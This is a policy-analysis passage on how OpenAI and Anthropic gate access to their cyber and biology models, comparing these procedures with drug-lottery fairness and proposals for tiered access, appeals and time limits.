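OpenAI now calls its Trusted Access for Cyber programme Daybreak. Individuals and organisations can apply for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, but only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red. OpenAI weighs an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion gives OpenAI a lot of room to favour well-known companies.

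The two developers treat independent researchers differently. Anthropic lets them apply for its most capable cyber model with defensive limits. OpenAI's Blue tier reduces refusals on some models, but OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, keeps the ordinary safeguards except for organisations in the Red tier. Organisations also need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised for security work.

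Individuals must be adults with a paid plan, pass an identity check and protect their account with a physical security key. OpenAI can suspend someone who no longer meets the security requirements, and fixing the problem doesn't automatically restore access. OpenAI's contract for organisations makes most customers cover third-party claims if misuse of their approved accounts breaks its terms. It also removes the usual limits on the customer's liability. A large security company can probably insure against this liability more easily than a small one.

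OpenAI doesn't say how long it takes to review Daybreak applications. In August its help page said verification did "not support retries or appeals". By late November OpenAI was letting some applicants try again, but its support staff still couldn't overrule a decision or explain the checks behind it.

OpenAI has admitted that a technical fault in its verification led it to remove some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue. It apologised and told them to apply again under current rules, with no guarantee of approval. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, one user describes reapplying and being found ineligible. Support staff had confirmed the fault but said they couldn't restore the earlier result.

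Another forum post, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, comes from a security researcher whom Anthropic had approved immediately. OpenAI's identity contractor accepted the researcher's documents, but OpenAI still refused access. Both complaints show that applicants can do little about a refusal nobody will explain. Two complaints aren't enough to tell how often this happens, because people who get through without trouble rarely write about it.

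OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that by September, thousands of people in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak. OpenAI didn't say how many had applied, so these figures don't show how hard it is to get in. The company also promised $1 billion in subsidised access and support, starting with American defenders who have little money, such as water companies and local governments.

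### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI's models for biology, GPT-Rosalind, are open only to institutions. Companies apply under a business agreement, and laboratories at American universities can apply through their lead researcher. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes another route, for trusted developers and government partners working on defences against disease. OpenAI approves each organisation for either everyday research or more advanced work, and monitors the everyday tier more strictly.

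A July version of OpenAI's *Request access* form set requirements for the research, the institution and the applicant. The research had to have a clear public benefit. The institution had to have ways to report misconduct and prevent misuse by insiders, with a named person responsible. It also had to limit access to approved people who needed it and protect their accounts. The applicant had to pass a government ID check.

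According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, refused applicants should follow the instructions in their decision notice or contact support. The page doesn't give a review time, mention an independent appeal, or state how many applicants there have been or how many were approved.

OpenAI runs a separate programme for organisations that want to use its general models for biology. The June terms in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* are stricter about removal than the Rosalind help page. Customers must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours, and OpenAI can end their access without a refund, at its sole discretion, if it thinks safety requires it. A reporting rule like this might have exposed the Discord group sooner, but it works only if the customer notices the problem and is willing to risk losing access by reporting it.

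### How fair the procedures are

Daniels and Sabin's four conditions show where these procedures are weakest:

| Procedure | Publicity | Relevance | Appeal | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betaseron and protease inhibitor lotteries | Good: patients knew the rules | Good if those in the draw had equal claims | No reason to reconsider a random result | By the company |
| Johnson & Johnson committee | Good on the process | Good: medical facts without names | No outside body could overrule Janssen | Outside advice, but no outside control |
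| Zolgensma lottery | Good | Disputed: urgency didn't count | A new draw every two weeks, but no appeal on need | By the company |
| Anthropic, cyber | Good on evidence, weaker on reasons for refusal | Mostly good | Reapply after seven days | By the company |
| Anthropic, life sciences | Poor: an invitation without criteria | Hard to judge | None described | No outside check described |
| OpenAI, cyber | Partial: broad factors and no explanation of failed checks | Mostly good | Another attempt if OpenAI offers one | By the company |
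| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Partial: general principles | Mostly good | Questions to support | By the company |

The AI programmes do fairly well on relevance, because even a refused applicant can see why a developer would ask about identity, security and intended use. They do badly on appeal and enforcement. The US government's role in Anthropic's top tier doesn't fix this, because applicants have to satisfy the government as well as Anthropic and still have nobody to complain to about Anthropic.

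The medical procedures are no better enforced, but a random draw leaves less room for favouritism. Anyone who knows the rules can at least ask whether the company followed them. Someone refused after OpenAI's identity check can't tell whether the refusal was a mistake, the result of a secret rule or a correct response to a real problem.

### Why a lottery doesn't work for a dangerous capability

A draw is a reasonable way to choose between two children with equally strong claims to Zolgensma, because a dose given to one isn't available to the other. A hosted model, by contrast, can serve both a hospital and a bank, so a developer has no reason to refuse either if both are safe. A draw would also give the applicants the developer wants to exclude the same chance as everyone else, even though they don't have an equal claim.

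Suppose 10,000 people apply and 100 of them are attackers. A lottery for 1,000 places would admit about 10 attackers and 990 honest applicants. A check that catches 90% of attackers and wrongly refuses 5% of honest applicants would admit the same number of attackers but 9,405 honest applicants. Attackers could also improve their odds in a lottery by applying under several names.

These figures are invented, and real checks may perform much worse. A passport check establishes who someone is but not what they intend to do. Checking an organisation isn't enough either, because the group that reached Mythos got in through a contractor. That is a good reason for Anthropic to cap the number of users in its higher tiers and require background checks on them.

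A lottery could still help after a developer has screened out dangerous applicants. Reviewers' time is scarce, as the delays for Red Team Access show, and so are free credits. The developer could allocate either by lottery among equally urgent applicants. It could then compare the winners with those still waiting, to find out whether early access led the winners to fix more flaws. Nobody could find this out for Glasswing, because Anthropic had deliberately chosen organisations that differed from the rest.

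### Proposals and what they would cost

Under an approach called differential access, a developer considers how securely each defender could use a model and how many other people depend on that defender. The developer could give a mildly risky model to almost everyone, but would give a very dangerous one only to a few capable organisations whose work protects many others. The most powerful models would therefore go to the makers of widely used software.

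It would also exclude some of the organisations that most need help. A small water company may serve a whole town and have nobody who can run a hacking model safely. The developer could give it finished test results instead of access to the model. Anthropic already allows something similar. Approved security companies can apply to use Claude on a customer's systems if the customer receives only work that the security company's staff have reviewed. The water company would have to trust the security company and probably pay it, and would still need someone to fix the security flaws.

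Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that public bodies run three tiers of access, for learning, for research and development, and for the most powerful systems. An assessor would consider a system's capabilities, autonomy, purpose and safety record, and how much harm it could cause where people use it. The system would go in the highest tier that any of these factors indicates, so a developer couldn't move a hacking agent into the learning tier by advertising it to students.

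Learning systems could be open-weight, while only vetted organisations could use the most powerful systems, through hosted access that records their activity. Toh and Jain recommend that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, certify the tiers using common criteria set by an international standards body. This would make it harder for a developer to set the rules in its own commercial interest.

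But public control doesn't guarantee a fair procedure, as the government's brief letter to Anthropic showed in June. Even after a model is assigned to a tier, someone has to decide whether a particular hospital qualifies to use it. Regulators would need staff who can test new models within weeks. Countries would also have to agree on the tiers, or a developer in one that hadn't could publish a comparable model for anyone to download. Under the proposal, the public would have no open versions of the most powerful models, even to study or run privately.

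A less ambitious reform would leave developers in charge but let refused applicants appeal to an outside panel. The panel could publish its criteria and review disputed cases without seeing applicants' names, as the Johnson & Johnson committee did, but unlike that committee it could overrule the company. It would need members cleared to see security evidence, and it might have to keep some of the reasons for its decisions secret so that attackers couldn't learn how to get approved.

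In the invented example above, the check refused 585 people, of whom 495, or 85%, were honest. If an appeal admitted 80% of the refused honest people and 10% of the refused attackers, it would let in 396 honest people and nine attackers, raising the number of attackers with access from 10 to 19. A developer might reasonably accept that for a defensive tier with close monitoring and refuse it for a tier that allows attacks on power grids. Correcting the developer's own mistakes should carry much less risk. OpenAI could restore access to people who lost it through its technical fault, unless it had found a separate reason to exclude them.

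Restrictions could also end when defenders have done enough, as Commey suggests, instead of on a fixed date. It is hard to choose a target that slow defenders can reach. By late May, open-source maintainers had patched only about one in seven of the serious flaws reported to them. A rule that required 90% to be patched could have kept Mythos restricted for a very long time, especially as new reports kept arriving. A developer that profits from selective access might be content with that delay.

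The rule would therefore also need a latest date, and a review whenever someone publishes a comparable open-weight model. The rule should count the patches users have installed, not just those developers have published. Installations are harder to count, particularly in hospitals and factories that don't report what software they run.

### Whether fairness reduces unofficial use

There is no good evidence, from the medical cases or elsewhere, that a fair admission procedure leads fewer people to seek unofficial access. Families kept raising money to buy Zolgensma after the lottery began, as one would expect when most children couldn't win a dose, however fair the draw.

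The AI cases don't settle the question either. The Discord group seems to have acted out of curiosity. Chinese customers buy Claude from resellers partly because they can't open an ordinary account, so a better appeals procedure for security professionals wouldn't help them. Fairness is more likely to matter to someone like the researcher OpenAI refused, who had a plausible claim and had applied through the official process. But that researcher already had access to Anthropic's programme and had no obvious need to break the rules.

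Between August and November, OpenAI went from allowing no retries to allowing some, which could have provided a test. The test would require comparing how often refused applicants borrowed or bought accounts before and after the change, and OpenAI has published no such comparison. The result would also have been hard to interpret because OpenAI required security keys from October, and these make accounts harder to lend whether or not people think the rules are fair.
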